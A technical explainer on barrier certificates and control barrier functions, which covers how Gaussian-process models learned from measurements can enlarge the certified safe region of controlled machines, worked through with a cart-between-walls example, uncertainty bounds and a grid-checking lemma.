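# Learning barrier certificates from data to enlarge the certified safe region of a controlled system

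## Safe regions and barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a mathematical proof that an automatically controlled machine, such as a car, a drone or a chemical reactor, will stay inside a given region of safe conditions for as long as it runs. The proof uses a barrier function, which assigns a number to every condition the machine can be in. This number is zero or more inside the region and negative outside it. If the controller can always keep the number from dropping below zero, the machine stays in the region, so the proof doesn't require simulating every path the machine might take.

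The proof requires a model of how the machine moves, and models of real machines are incomplete. With a poor model, an engineer can certify only a small region. Measurements taken inside that region improve the model, so the engineer can certify a larger region, where the machine can then collect more data. Several methods from control engineering and machine learning use this cycle. They all take their basic concepts from the simpler case in which the engineer knows the dynamics exactly.

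### Allowed states and safe states

Control theory describes a machine by its state x, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and by the control u, the inputs that the controller may choose at each moment. Most work on barrier certificates for controlled machines assumes a control-affine system,

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The term f(x) gives the motion that happens with no input at all, and g(x) gives the effect of each input on each component of the state. The dependence on x may be as nonlinear as one likes, but u enters only through multiplication by g(x), and this makes the computations further on cheap. Both functions have to be Lipschitz, meaning that there is a bound on how fast they change per unit of distance. The equation then has exactly one solution from each starting state. Motors and brakes have limits, so u must also lie in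 a set U of permitted controls.

The designer adds rules about what must not happen, such as hitting a wall or leaving the lane. The allowed set consists of the states that break no rule at this moment, but some of these states are unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is in the allowed set, but it cannot brake in time. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) calls an allowed state irrecoverable if it leads to a violation whatever the controller does next. The viability kernel is the allowed set without its irrecoverable states, which is the largest set of states from which some control keeps the system allowed forever.

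A set is forward invariant under a controller if the system, once inside, never leaves. Hobbs and colleagues stress that this property depends on both the system and its controller, so the same set can be invariant under one controller but not another. The viability kernel is the largest part of the allowed set that some permitted controller can make invariant.

Engineers can rarely compute the kernel. The standard general method solves a partial differential equation on a grid over all states, and according to *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021), it typically fails beyond four state dimensions because the computation required grows exponentially. Engineers instead work with a certified region C, a part of the kernel that they have proved invariant. When the region grows in steps, C₀ is the starting region and Cₙ is the region after n expansions.

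### A cart between two walls

A cart on a straight track with walls at −1 and 1 is an example small enough to solve completely. In this example, x is the position alone and v is the velocity, so the state is the pair (x, v). The control u is the acceleration, with |u| ≤ 1, and the dynamics are ẋ = v and v̇ = u. Control theorists call this system the double integrator and still test new methods on it. For example, *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) used it with the same limit on u and a single wall.

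Suppose the cart is moving right at speed v. Under full braking, u = −1, it needs a time v to stop and covers a distance v²/2 on the way. It stops before the wall exactly when x + v²/2 ≤ 1, which is the same as

v ≤ √(2(1 − x)).

This is the braking curve. For a cart moving left the mirror image applies: v ≥ −√(2(1 + x)).

At x = 0.5 with v = 1.5, the cart is well clear of the wall and breaks no rule, but it needs a distance of 1.125 to stop and has only 0.5 left. Under full braking it reaches the wall after 0.38 time units, still moving at about 1.12. Gentler braking would put it further to the right at every instant, so no permitted control can keep it from reaching the wall, and the state is irrecoverable.

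From a state on or below the braking curve the cart can brake to a standstill and then sit there with u = 0. The viability kernel therefore consists of the states with |x| ≤ 1 that lie between the two curves. The part with v ≥ 0 has area

∫ √(2(1 − x)) dx from −1 to 1 = √2 · (2/3) · 2^(3/2) = 8/3,

and the part with v ≤ 0 has the same area, which makes 16/3, or about 5.33, in total. The allowed set is infinite by comparison, since no rule limits the speed. The highest speed anywhere in the kernel is 2, for a cart that is just leaving one wall and heading for the other. Even among the allowed states with |v| ≤ 2, which cover an area of 8, one third are irrecoverable.

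A barrier function for the cart has to take account of stopping distance. The obvious candidate for the right-hand wall is the remaining distance, 1 − x, and Chen and colleagues point out two faults in it. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain u, so the controller has no immediate influence on it. It is also non-negative at x = 1 with v > 0, where the cart is about to go through the wall. Their remedy, for a single wall, is to subtract the stopping distance. With two walls this gives a pair of functions:

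h₊ = 1 − x − max(v, 0)²/2 and h₋ = 1 + x − max(−v, 0)²/2.

The kernel is exactly the set where both are at least zero, so the smaller of the two serves as its barrier function h. The same braking term appears in the lane-keeping example in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016). In that example, a simulated car with bounded sideways acceleration has to stay within 0.9 metres of the lane's centre.

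*Constant-Sum High-Order Barrier Functions for Safety Between Parallel Boundaries* (2025) shows the problem with covering both walls with one smooth function of position, such as 1 − x². The slope of this function is zero in the middle of the track. Adding a velocity term in the usual way gives c₁(1 − x²) − 2xv, with c₁ a positive constant, but the control still drops out of the condition at x = 0. The condition there becomes a speed limit, and the controller can do nothing if the cart is already exceeding it. The paper's solution is again to use one function per wall.

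A certified region can be sound and still be much smaller than the kernel. For example, the unit disc x² + v² ≤ 1, with h = 1 − x² − v², is invariant under the control u = −x, which acts like a spring and keeps x² + v² constant. This control is permitted because |x| ≤ 1 on the disc. The disc has area π, about 59% of the kernel's area. An engineer with only this proof would have to keep the cart out of the other 41%, although every state there is recoverable. The gap is wider when the dynamics are unknown.

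### The barrier condition and its relaxation

Barrier certificates for safety come from Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. They considered a system whose controller is already fixed, a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. Their sign convention is the reverse of the one now usual. Written for h, they required h ≥ 0 at every starting state, h < 0 at every unsafe state, and

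ḣ ≥ 0,

where ḣ = (∂h/∂x)ẋ is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. The proof takes one line. Along any trajectory h starts at zero or above and never decreases, so the trajectory cannot arrive at a state where h is negative. Nobody has to solve the equations of motion, which for nonlinear systems is usually impossible anyway.

Prajna and Jadbabaie also gave a weaker version, in which ḣ ≥ 0 has to hold only on the boundary of the region, where h = 0. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this idea back to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s and that others rediscovered around 1970. Ames and colleagues note that the gradient of h must not vanish on the boundary. For instance, with ẋ = 1 and h = −x³, ḣ is zero at the boundary point x = 0, so the condition holds, but the system still moves out of the region.

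The boundary condition also has a computational drawback. The states where it applies depend on h itself, so the functions that satisfy it do not form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of two valid functions may be invalid. Efficient search methods need convexity, and requiring ḣ ≥ 0 at every state restores it.

Requiring that neither h₊ nor h₋ ever decrease is very restrictive, as the cart shows. Their sum is 2 − v²/2, which equals 2 when v = 0. If the cart starts at rest, the sum can never fall below 2, so v must remain zero and the controller can never move the cart, even in the middle of an empty track.

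The relaxed barrier condition is

ḣ + γh ≥ 0, with a constant γ > 0.

Deep inside the region h is large, and the condition lets it fall at a rate of up to γh. Near the boundary the permitted rate shrinks, and on the boundary itself it is zero. To see that the region stays invariant, multiply the condition by e^(γt). The left-hand side becomes the time derivative of e^(γt)h, so that quantity never decreases, and

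h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−γt) h(x(0)) ≥ 0.

With γ = 1, a barrier function that starts at 1 can fall no lower than 0.37 within one time unit and 0.05 within three, and it cannot reach zero in finite time. The system may move toward the boundary if it slows its approach as it gets closer. A trajectory that starts exactly on the boundary is guaranteed to stay in the region if either the condition also holds in a margin outside the region, or the gradient of h is non-zero on the boundary, so that Nagumo's theorem applies.

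Kong, He and colleagues (2013), in *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems*, proved essentially this result for systems without a free control, and noted that the condition is still convex for a fixed γ. The relaxation therefore requires no extra computation. Wang, Han and Egerstedt (2018), in *Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares*, computed a certified region under each condition for a damped oscillator with a nonlinear spring, where the starting states formed one disc and the unsafe states another. The relaxed condition gave a much larger region.

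The general form of the relaxed condition is ḣ ≥ −α(h), where α is any increasing function with α(0) = 0. The version with γ is the case in which α is a straight line. Ames and colleagues proved in 2016 that whenever a closed and bounded region with a smooth h is forward invariant, some α makes the condition true throughout it. If the designer can choose α freely, then, no weaker condition could certify more regions of this kind. Restricting α to a straight line may exclude some of them, but not those where the motion at every boundary point is strictly inward. Methods that learn from data to expand a region generally accept this restriction because a straight line is simple.

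### Control barrier functions and the safety filter

In everything so far the controller was given in advance. A control barrier function, or CBF, drops that assumption. It is a function h for which, at every state of the region, at least one permitted control u satisfies

(∂h/∂x)(f(x) + g(x)u) + γh(x) ≥ 0.

Earlier control versions of barrier certificates kept the stricter condition ḣ ≥ 0. Ames and colleagues introduced the form with the relaxed condition and showed that any Lipschitz controller whose inputs always satisfy it keeps the region forward invariant. The same h therefore certifies every such controller, including those designed later.

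For the cart moving right, ḣ₊ = −v(1 + u), and the inequality becomes an upper limit on the acceleration:

u ≤ γh₊/v − 1.

Full braking satisfies it everywhere in the kernel, so h₊ qualifies. h₋ does not limit u while the cart moves right. The table gives the largest acceleration that each condition allows at five states, capped at the cart's maximum of 1.

| Position x | Speed v | h₊ | Limit under ḣ ≥ 0 | Limit with γ = 1 | Limit with γ = 5 |
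|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 | −1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | −1 | −0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.095 | −1 | −0.89 | −0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The condition ḣ ≥ 0 requires a moving cart to brake as hard as it can at all times, while the relaxed condition requires this only on the braking curve. A small γ makes the cart brake early and gently, and a large γ delays the braking. The choice of γ changes how the cart behaves inside the certified region, but the region itself is the same for every γ in the table.

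A safety filter puts the inequality to work. Some other controller, which may be a person, a planning program or a neural network, proposes a control û. The filter replaces it with the nearest control that keeps the barrier condition true:

minimise ‖u − û‖² over u in U, subject to (∂h/∂x)(f(x) + g(x)u) + γh(x) ≥ 0.

At each moment the state is known, so f(x), g(x), h(x) and the gradient are fixed, and the constraint is linear in u because the system is control-affine. If linear bounds describe U, the problem is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. A computer can solve a small one many times a second. Ames and colleagues mention related programs that ran at 200 to 1,000 cycles per second on walking robots and scale-model cars.

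The cart's filter needs no solver. While the cart moves right, the filter passes on the smaller of û and the limit γh₊/v − 1. If a driver holds the throttle fully open towards the right-hand wall, the cart accelerates fully at first, then less, then brakes, and finally creeps towards x = 1 without reaching it.

Aircraft already use a cruder safety device of this kind. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn over the Arizona desert in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. That system switches to a fixed recovery manoeuvre at the last moment, whereas a CBF filter changes the control gradually. Neither safety argument depends on what the main controller is, so the approach appeals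 to people who want to run learned controllers whose inner workings they cannot verify.

The invariance theorem assumes a Lipschitz controller. In 2016 Ames and colleagues showed that their program yields one when the input is unlimited, but they could not show this for limited inputs. The theory also treats time as continuous, while a digital controller acts in steps. For stepwise systems, Luo and Ma require that whenever h is at least zero at one step, it is also at least zero at the next. If the continuous-time inequality also holds in a margin outside the region, where h is negative, it makes h rise and so draws the system back after noise or a modelling error has pushed it out. Ames and colleagues count this among the practical advantages of the relaxed form.

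### Barrier regions and Lyapunov regions

Control engineers used Lyapunov functions to certify regions long before barrier certificates. A Lyapunov function V is zero at a rest point of the system, positive everywhere else, and decreases along trajectories. If V decreases throughout a sublevel set, the states with V(x) ≤ c, then that set is forward invariant. Every trajectory in the set also converges to the rest point, which is a stronger property than invariance.

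A barrier region does not guarantee that the system settles. Under the spring-like control u = −x, the cart stays safe in its unit disc but swings from side to side forever.

The stronger conclusion costs space. If V decreases throughout a sublevel set, then every smaller sublevel set is invariant too, and the system has to keep moving inwards through all of them. A barrier function has to protect only the outermost boundary. Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, show the difference on a two-dimensional polynomial system without control:

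ẋ₁ = x₂ + 0.8x₂², ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂ + x₁²x₂.

They looked for the best region of each type among polynomials of degree two, using sum-of-squares programs, which prove a polynomial non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The Lyapunov region is V* ≤ 1 with

V* = 1.343x₁² + 0.5155x₁x₂ + 1.152x₂²,

and the barrier region is h* ≥ 0 with

h* = 1 − 0.4254x₁ − 0.3248x₂ − 0.8616x₁² − 0.2846x₁x₂ − 0.7549x₂².

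Both regions are ellipses, so their areas follow from the coefficients. The matrix of the quadratic part of V* has diagonal entries 1.343 and 1.152 and off-diagonal entry 0.2578. Its determinant is 1.481, so the area is π/√1.481, or about 2.58. The linear terms of h* shift the centre to about (−0.22, −0.17), where h* reaches its maximum of 1.075. The determinant of its quadratic part is 0.630, so the area is 1.075π/√0.630, or about 4.25. The barrier region is about 65% larger.

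Much of the gain comes from that shift. A quadratic Lyapunov function has its minimum at the rest point, so its ellipses must be centred there, while a barrier ellipse can be centred wherever the dynamics allow. The barrier ellipse is larger but does not quite contain the Lyapunov ellipse. For example, the point (0.57, 0.57) is just inside the Lyapunov region (V* is about 0.98) but just outside the barrier region (h* is about −0.05).

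The size of the advantage is specific to this system, but Wang, Han and Egerstedt proved that a barrier region of the largest possible volume is never smaller than the largest sublevel set of a given Lyapunov function. If V ≤ c is a valid sublevel set, then h = c − V has ḣ = −V̇ ≥ 0 throughout the set, so h satisfies the strict barrier condition and therefore the relaxed one. Every Lyapunov region is thus also a barrier region, and a search over barrier functions will find a region at least as large if it finds the true optimum.

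An engineer who also needs convergence can keep part of the gain. The same paper requires V to decrease at every state of the barrier region except the rest point, but doesn't require the region to be a sublevel set. The barrier condition keeps trajectories inside the region, and the decrease in V brings them to the rest point.

Convergence is often irrelevant for a machine that is collecting data. To learn how the air behaves in an unfamiliar part of its certified region, a drone must fly there and stay long enough to take measurements. A certificate that constantly forces it back towards hover interferes with this. Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt chose barrier certificates for their learning quadrotor for this reason.

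## What measurements say about unknown dynamics

The certificates for the cart used the exact functions f and g. With an approximate model, the barrier condition may hold for the model but fail for the machine. In their quadrotor paper, Wang and colleagues collect the whole error of the model in one extra term:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x).

Here f and g are the engineer's model, and d(x) is the part of the motion that the model leaves out, such as air resistance or the effect of a wrong mass. A certificate needs a bound on d at every state in the region, including those where nobody has taken a measurement.

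### Measuring the unknown term

No sensor reads d directly. But the engineer knows the state and the input at each moment, and can subtract the motion that the model predicts from the motion that the sensors show:

d̂(x) = observed ẋ − (f(x) + g(x)u).

If the cart's input is u = 0.3 and the cart accelerates at 0.45, the measured value of d is 0.15.

Many machines have sensors for the state but not for its rate of change. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) suggests estimating the rate from successive states, but this amplifies the measurement noise. If each reading of the cart's velocity has a typical error of 0.001 and readings are 0.01 time units apart, the computed acceleration has a typical error of √2 · 0.001/0.01, or about 0.14.

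Writing the error as d(x) also assumes that it depends only on the state. A brake that delivers 80% of its rated force violates this assumption, because the error grows with u. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) handles such cases by learning the sum f(x) + g(x)u as a whole. The simpler form, d(x), is enough to show how the method works.

### Gaussian process regression

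A measurement at one state is useful elsewhere only if d changes gradually. Gaussian process (GP) regression makes this idea quantitative. It treats the values of d at any finite set of states as random variables with a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel, κ(x, x′), gives the covariance of the values at two states. A common choice is

κ(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)),

where s is the typical size of d, and the length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which d changes noticeably. When d has several components, each gets its own GP. Before any measurement the expected value of d is zero everywhere, which amounts to assuming that the engineer's model is right on average.

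Suppose that y is the list of measurements d̂(x₁), …, d̂(x_w). The prediction for d(x) is then a normal distribution with mean and variance

m(x) = c(x)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y,

σ²(x) = κ(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹c(x).

The vector c(x) lists the covariances between x and each measured state, the matrix K lists those among the measured states, and σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. Measurements near x have large entries in c(x) and so tend to get more weight, while the inverse matrix reduces the weight of measurements that are noisy or largely repeat one another. The variance is its value before any data, κ(x, x), minus a second term that gives the reduction due to the measurements.

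For a fixed kernel, σ(x) depends on where the engineer measured but not on the measured values y, which do not appear in the variance formula. The intervals are therefore just as narrow when the data are very surprising as when they are expected.

As an example, take s = 0.375, σₙ = 0.1 and a single measurement of 0.2.

| Distance from the measured state | Mean m | Standard deviation σ | Half-width 2σ |
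|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.097 | 0.19 |
| 1 length scale | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 2 length scales | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Very far | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

One measurement cuts the uncertainty to about a quarter at the state itself and has almost no effect two length scales away.

### The robust barrier condition

With the extra term in the dynamics, the rate of change of h is

ḣ = (∂h/∂x)(f(x) + g(x)u + d(x)).

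The engineer cannot evaluate this, because d(x) is unknown. The GP supplies an interval for each component of d, namely m(x) ± kσ(x), where the multiplier k sets the level of confidence. The robust barrier condition requires some permitted control to satisfy the barrier condition for every d in these intervals:

max over u, min over d of (∂h/∂x)(f(x) + g(x)u + d) + γh(x) ≥ 0.

The control and the unknown term appear in separate summands, so the minimum over d can be computed on its own. Write d = m(x) + e, where each component of e lies between −kσ(x) and kσ(x) for that component. The part that contains d becomes

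(∂h/∂x)m(x) + (∂h/∂x)e.

The worst e pushes each component as far as its interval allows, in the direction that lowers h. Where h increases with a component, the worst error is −kσ, and where h decreases it is +kσ. Either way the loss is kσ times the absolute value of the slope, added up over the components. The result is the condition that Wang and colleagues use:

max over u of (∂h/∂x)g(x)u + (∂h/∂x)(f(x) + m(x)) − k|∂h/∂x|σ(x) + γh(x) ≥ 0.

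Unlike the condition for known dynamics, this one uses the mean m(x) to correct the model and the penalty k|∂h/∂x|σ(x) to account for the remaining uncertainty. Neither term contains u, so the safety filter is still a quadratic program. Because the penalty is a product, uncertainty about a component adds nothing to it at states where h does not depend on that component.

### The cart with a disturbance

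Suppose an unknown push acts on the cart, so that v̇ = u + d with |d| ≤ Δ. This corresponds to a GP with mean zero and kσ = Δ at every state.

The old barrier function for the right-hand wall, h₊ = 1 − x − v²/2 for v > 0, no longer works. Under full braking its rate of change is −vd, which can be as low as −vΔ. The barrier condition requires a nonnegative rate on the boundary, where h₊ = 0, so it fails there.

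The repair is to count only on the braking power that is certain. If the push is towards the wall, full braking slows the cart at a rate of 1 − Δ, so the stopping distance is v²/(2(1 − Δ)). The new function is

h₊ = 1 − x − v²/(2(1 − Δ)),

and for the worst push ḣ₊ = −v(1 + u)/(1 − Δ). This is zero under full braking, so the robust condition holds throughout the region. Both braking curves shrink by the factor √(1 − Δ), and the certifiable area is

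(16/3)√(1 − Δ).

| Bound Δ | σ, if k = 2 | Certain braking power 1 − Δ | Stopping distance from v = 1 | Certifiable area | Share of the kernel without a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 50% |
| 0.19 | 0.095 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 4.80 | 90% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 5.33 | 100% |

Enlarging the certified region requires better data, because no other choice of h could certify more for the same Δ. The data have not ruled out a constant push of Δ towards the right-hand wall, and under that push every state above the new curve is irrecoverable.

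Most of the benefit comes from the early reductions in Δ. Reducing Δ from 0.75 to 0.19 adds 2.13 to the certifiable area, while reducing it from 0.19 to 0 adds only 0.53. If Δ is 1 or more, the brakes may be no stronger than the push, so the certifiable area is zero and an engineer has no certified region to start from.

### One state or all states at once

Wang and colleagues give k = 2 for 95.5% confidence and k = 3 for 99.7%, the usual figures for a normal distribution. These confidence levels apply to one component of d at one state, but the invariance proof requires the barrier condition to hold at every state the machine might visit.

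With k = 2, each interval holds with probability 95.5%, but the chance that all of them hold can be much lower. If the errors at 100 states were independent, it would be 0.955¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. Restoring a joint chance of 95.5% would take k = 3.5, and with a million independent states it would take about 5.5. Errors at neighbouring states are in fact strongly correlated, so a continuous region behaves like some smaller number of independent states. Wang and colleagues do not work out the right multiplier for this case. Their lemma uses a Lipschitz margin to cover the gaps between sampled states, but it applies the confidence for a single state to the whole region without further argument, so the stated probability does not follow with k = 2.

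*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) computes the multipliers for a simulated system with two states and one input. It draws the true dynamics at random from a GP, takes 100 noise-free measurements, calculates a safe set from them by solving a differential equation on a grid, and compares this set with the true one. To set the multiplier for the grid, the paper draws many possible dynamics from the GP given the data, records the largest error of each in units of σ, and takes the value that the required share of these errors stay below. For the continuous domain, the multiplier is the expected largest error plus √(2 ln(1/δ)), where δ is the accepted probability of failure.

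| Required probability | Multiplier, grid only | True safe set recovered | Multiplier, all states and inputs | True safe set recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.26 | 78.8% | 5.48 | 69.8% |
| 90% | 4.73 | 74.6% | 6.45 | 63.0% |
| 99.9% | 5.63 | 68.3% | 8.02 | 48.7% |

The multiplier must exceed 4 for even a 50% chance that every error on the grid stays within its bound. These figures are specific to this system, and each bound is an ellipse covering two components together, so they do not transfer exactly to separate intervals. They still suggest that k = 2 is far too small for a joint guarantee. A multiplier large enough for that guarantee shrinks the certified region, but in this system the remaining region is still useful.

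### Bounds for a fixed unknown function

The probabilities that Oh and colleagues calculate are correct if d is a random draw from the chosen GP, but the air around a particular drone doesn't come from a distribution the engineer chose. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore assume that d is a fixed function and limit how complicated it can be.

The limit uses a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of all weighted sums of copies of the kernel, each centred at some state, together with the limits of such sums. For a sum with weights αᵢ and centres xᵢ, the squared norm is the sum of αᵢαⱼκ(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs (i, j). Taller functions have a larger norm, as do functions that vary more quickly than the kernel.

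The assumption is that the squared norm of d is at most a known number B. With bounded noise, the error then satisfies

|d(x) − m(x)| ≤ √βₙ · σ(x), with βₙ = 2B + 300Γₙ ln³(n/δ),

at all states and for every number of measurements n at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The quantity Γₙ is the most information that n measurements could give about d, and it grows slowly for common kernels. This is a uniform bound of the kind that the invariance proof needs.

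Its constants make it almost useless in practice. With n = 100, δ = 0.05 and Γₙ only 1, √βₙ is above 360, so for the cart, σ would have to fall below 1/360 before the engineer could certify any region.

In their experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues set the multiplier to 2 and treated the model error as a random draw from the GP after all. They simulated an inverted pendulum whose controller came from a frictionless linear model with a mass of 0.10 kg instead of 0.15 kg. The safe region computed from that model contained states from which the simulated pendulum would fall. After 100 measurements, the learned region lay inside the true safe region. This is encouraging, but one successful simulation does not provide the missing guarantee. The calculation also included a margin for the gaps between sampled states, which may have absorbed errors in the intervals.

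The shortcut also became common in the neighbouring field of safe Bayesian optimisation, in which an algorithm tunes a controller on a running machine and must never try a dangerous setting. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that, as far as they know, all earlier implementations of the popular SafeOpt family replaced the theoretical multiplier with a constant, usually 2. Their numerical tests found significant violations of the resulting bounds even in fairly benign cases. They add that newer theoretical bounds give intervals only slightly wider than the common shortcuts do, so the huge constants of 2016 no longer justify using a shortcut.

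### Tighter bounds

The usual bounds multiply a single σ(x) by one large factor, although the error comes from both a lack of measurements near x and noise in the measurements. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) bounds the two parts separately, so the factor for noise no longer inflates the uncertainty in unexplored places where noise plays little role. In a control test with one state variable, the new bound soon let a controller find a provably safe input at more of the test states than a widely used bound from 2013 did. A bound from 2021 was ahead by at most about one percentage point while data were scarce, and fell behind as more were collected.

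Their results also extend to correlated noise, which arises when accelerations are computed from successive velocities, because the error in each velocity reading enters two neighbouring differences. In *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025) assume a norm limit for the unknown function and another for the noise, instead of a probability distribution, and compute the largest and smallest values that d(x) could take given the data. Each bound is a GP mean plus a multiple of σ, with the noise setting chosen separately for each state. No tighter bound is possible under those assumptions. Because the bounds are worst-case, they also hold at all states simultaneously.

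### Where the norm limit comes from

All these bounds for a fixed function need a number for the norm, and engineers have no reliable way to get one. Fiedler and colleagues argue that established engineering knowledge does not currently provide it. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) still lists finding a reliable limit on the norm that is not too loose as an open problem. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026), which derives a uniform bound for a faster approximate GP, also assumes that this limit is given.

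*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer study behind the paper by Fiedler and colleagues, shows that setting this limit too low can easily lead to safety violations. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025), Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli recommend a generous overestimate when in doubt, which keeps the guarantee but may slow exploration. According to the 2024 study, however, a very loose limit can stop exploration entirely. For the cart, for example, a bound of Δ ≥ 1 leaves no area in which to collect the data that would tighten it.

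One response is to estimate the norm from samples. The smoothest curve through finitely many points never has a larger norm than the true function, so using that curve's norm as the estimate gives a value that is too low. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, compute the curve's norm on finer and finer grids and extrapolate. Their theory gives the rate at which the values should converge. On test functions with known norms, the method designed to give an upper limit came within 0.6% of the true value each time, though in one case it fell slightly below, at 4.49873 instead of 4.49880. The same tests show why guessing the norm is unreliable, since sin(2πx) has a norm of 4.5, 21 or 65 under three kernels from the same family.

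The method needs noise-free values on a dense grid over the whole domain, but a system that is still enlarging its certified region cannot safely visit the whole domain. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a situation closer to this one. The paper presents an algorithm that estimates the norm during exploration, with statistical guarantees, and applies it to a real inverted pendulum.

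Fiedler and colleagues prefer to avoid the norm. If d changes by at most L per unit of distance and the noise never exceeds E, then a measurement at xᵢ implies

|d(x) − d̂(xᵢ)| ≤ L‖x − xᵢ‖ + E.

An engineer can sometimes derive L from physics or a detailed simulation, so the Lipschitz assumption is easier to examine. But it can shrink the certified region, because one constant has to cover the fastest change anywhere in the domain. In tests by Oh and colleagues, the GP method recovered more of the true safe set than a Lipschitz method, even though the Lipschitz method used a constant computed from the true dynamics.

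### A wrong kernel or noise level

The kernel is also an assumption, and a bad choice can produce intervals that are narrow and wrong. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, tested several kernels on a simulated system whose missing term was the square of the velocity. With the smooth RBF kernel given earlier, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value at only 34% of the test points. The typical error was 0.23, about five times the GP's average σ of 0.043. Coverage rose to 74.5% with a rougher kernel, Matérn-5/2, and to 100% with a quadratic kernel, which matches the true term.

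Average prediction error does not show this overconfidence. The RBF kernel was overconfident but had smaller errors than the Matérn kernel, so an engineer comparing them by average error would have chosen it. In a separate run of the full method, the intervals covered just 37% of the test points during the first three rounds, when the algorithm was already using them to certify regions. The simulated system violated no constraints, but the GP intervals at that stage could not have justified confidence that it would satisfy them.

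Tonini and colleagues advise checking how many measurements kept out of the fit fall within the intervals, and multiplying σ by a correction factor until enough of them do. This catches gross errors, but it tests the intervals only at states the machine has already visited, while enlarging the region depends on intervals at states it has not visited.

A wrong noise level has a similar effect. In the earlier example with one measurement, suppose the engineer enters σₙ = 0.1 when the true noise is 0.3. The GP still gives a half-width of 0.19 at the measured state, but the typical error there is about 0.28, and the nominal 95.5% interval contains d only about half the time. Overstating the noise is much safer. Teutsch and colleagues note that their guarantees still hold if the engineer enters an upper limit on the noise level instead of its exact value. If the engineer enters 0.3 when the true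 value is 0.1, the half-width grows to 0.47. With that uncertainty at every state and a mean of zero, the cart's certifiable area would be 3.9 instead of 4.8.

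## Checking a whole region from finitely many points

Once the data give an interval for d at every state, a computer can test the robust barrier condition at any single state. But the invariance proof requires the condition to hold at all of the infinitely many states in the certified region. For polynomial dynamics, a sum-of-squares program can sometimes verify the condition at all of them at once, but the mean and standard deviation of a GP are usually not polynomials. Most methods that learn from data therefore test finitely many states and need a further argument for the states in between.

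### The grid lemma

Let q(x) be the left-hand side of the robust barrier condition, with the best control and the worst d that the data allow. The condition is q(x) ≥ 0, so q measures the slack at x. If q cannot change quickly, a large enough slack at one state guarantees a non-negative slack at nearby states.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a lemma. Cover the region with a grid so that every state lies within τ/2 of a grid point. Let L_h and L_ḣ be Lipschitz constants of h and of its rate of change ḣ. If

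q(x) ≥ (L_ḣ + γL_h)τ

at every grid point, then q(x) ≥ 0 at every state.

The proof uses the fact that every state x is within τ/2 of its nearest grid point. From that grid point to x, ḣ falls by at most L_ḣτ/2 and γh by at most γL_hτ/2. The slack at x is therefore at least (L_ḣ + γL_h)τ/2, which is positive. This also means the required margin is twice as large as necessary.

When Wang and colleagues search for a larger region, they test only the grid points inside it. But a state near the boundary may be closest to a grid point just outside the region, so a complete check has to include such points too.

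A system with one state variable shows how the numbers work out. Let x be the difference between a tank's temperature and its set point, and suppose that the controller pulls it back according to ẋ = −x + d, with |d| ≤ 0.9. The region is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, with h = 1 − x² and γ = 1. The worst d pushes the temperature outwards, so ḣ = 2x² − 1.8|x| and

q(x) = 1 − 1.8|x| + x².

The slack is 1 in the middle of the region, 0.2 at its ends and lowest at |x| = 0.9, where it is 0.19. The slope of ḣ is at most 2.2 and that of h is at most 2, so the lemma requires a slack of 4.2τ. An evenly spaced grid needs 45 points to meet this requirement, or 22 with the halved margin. The slopes of ḣ and h partly cancel, so the slope of q itself is at most 1.8, and using this bound reduces the number of points to 10.

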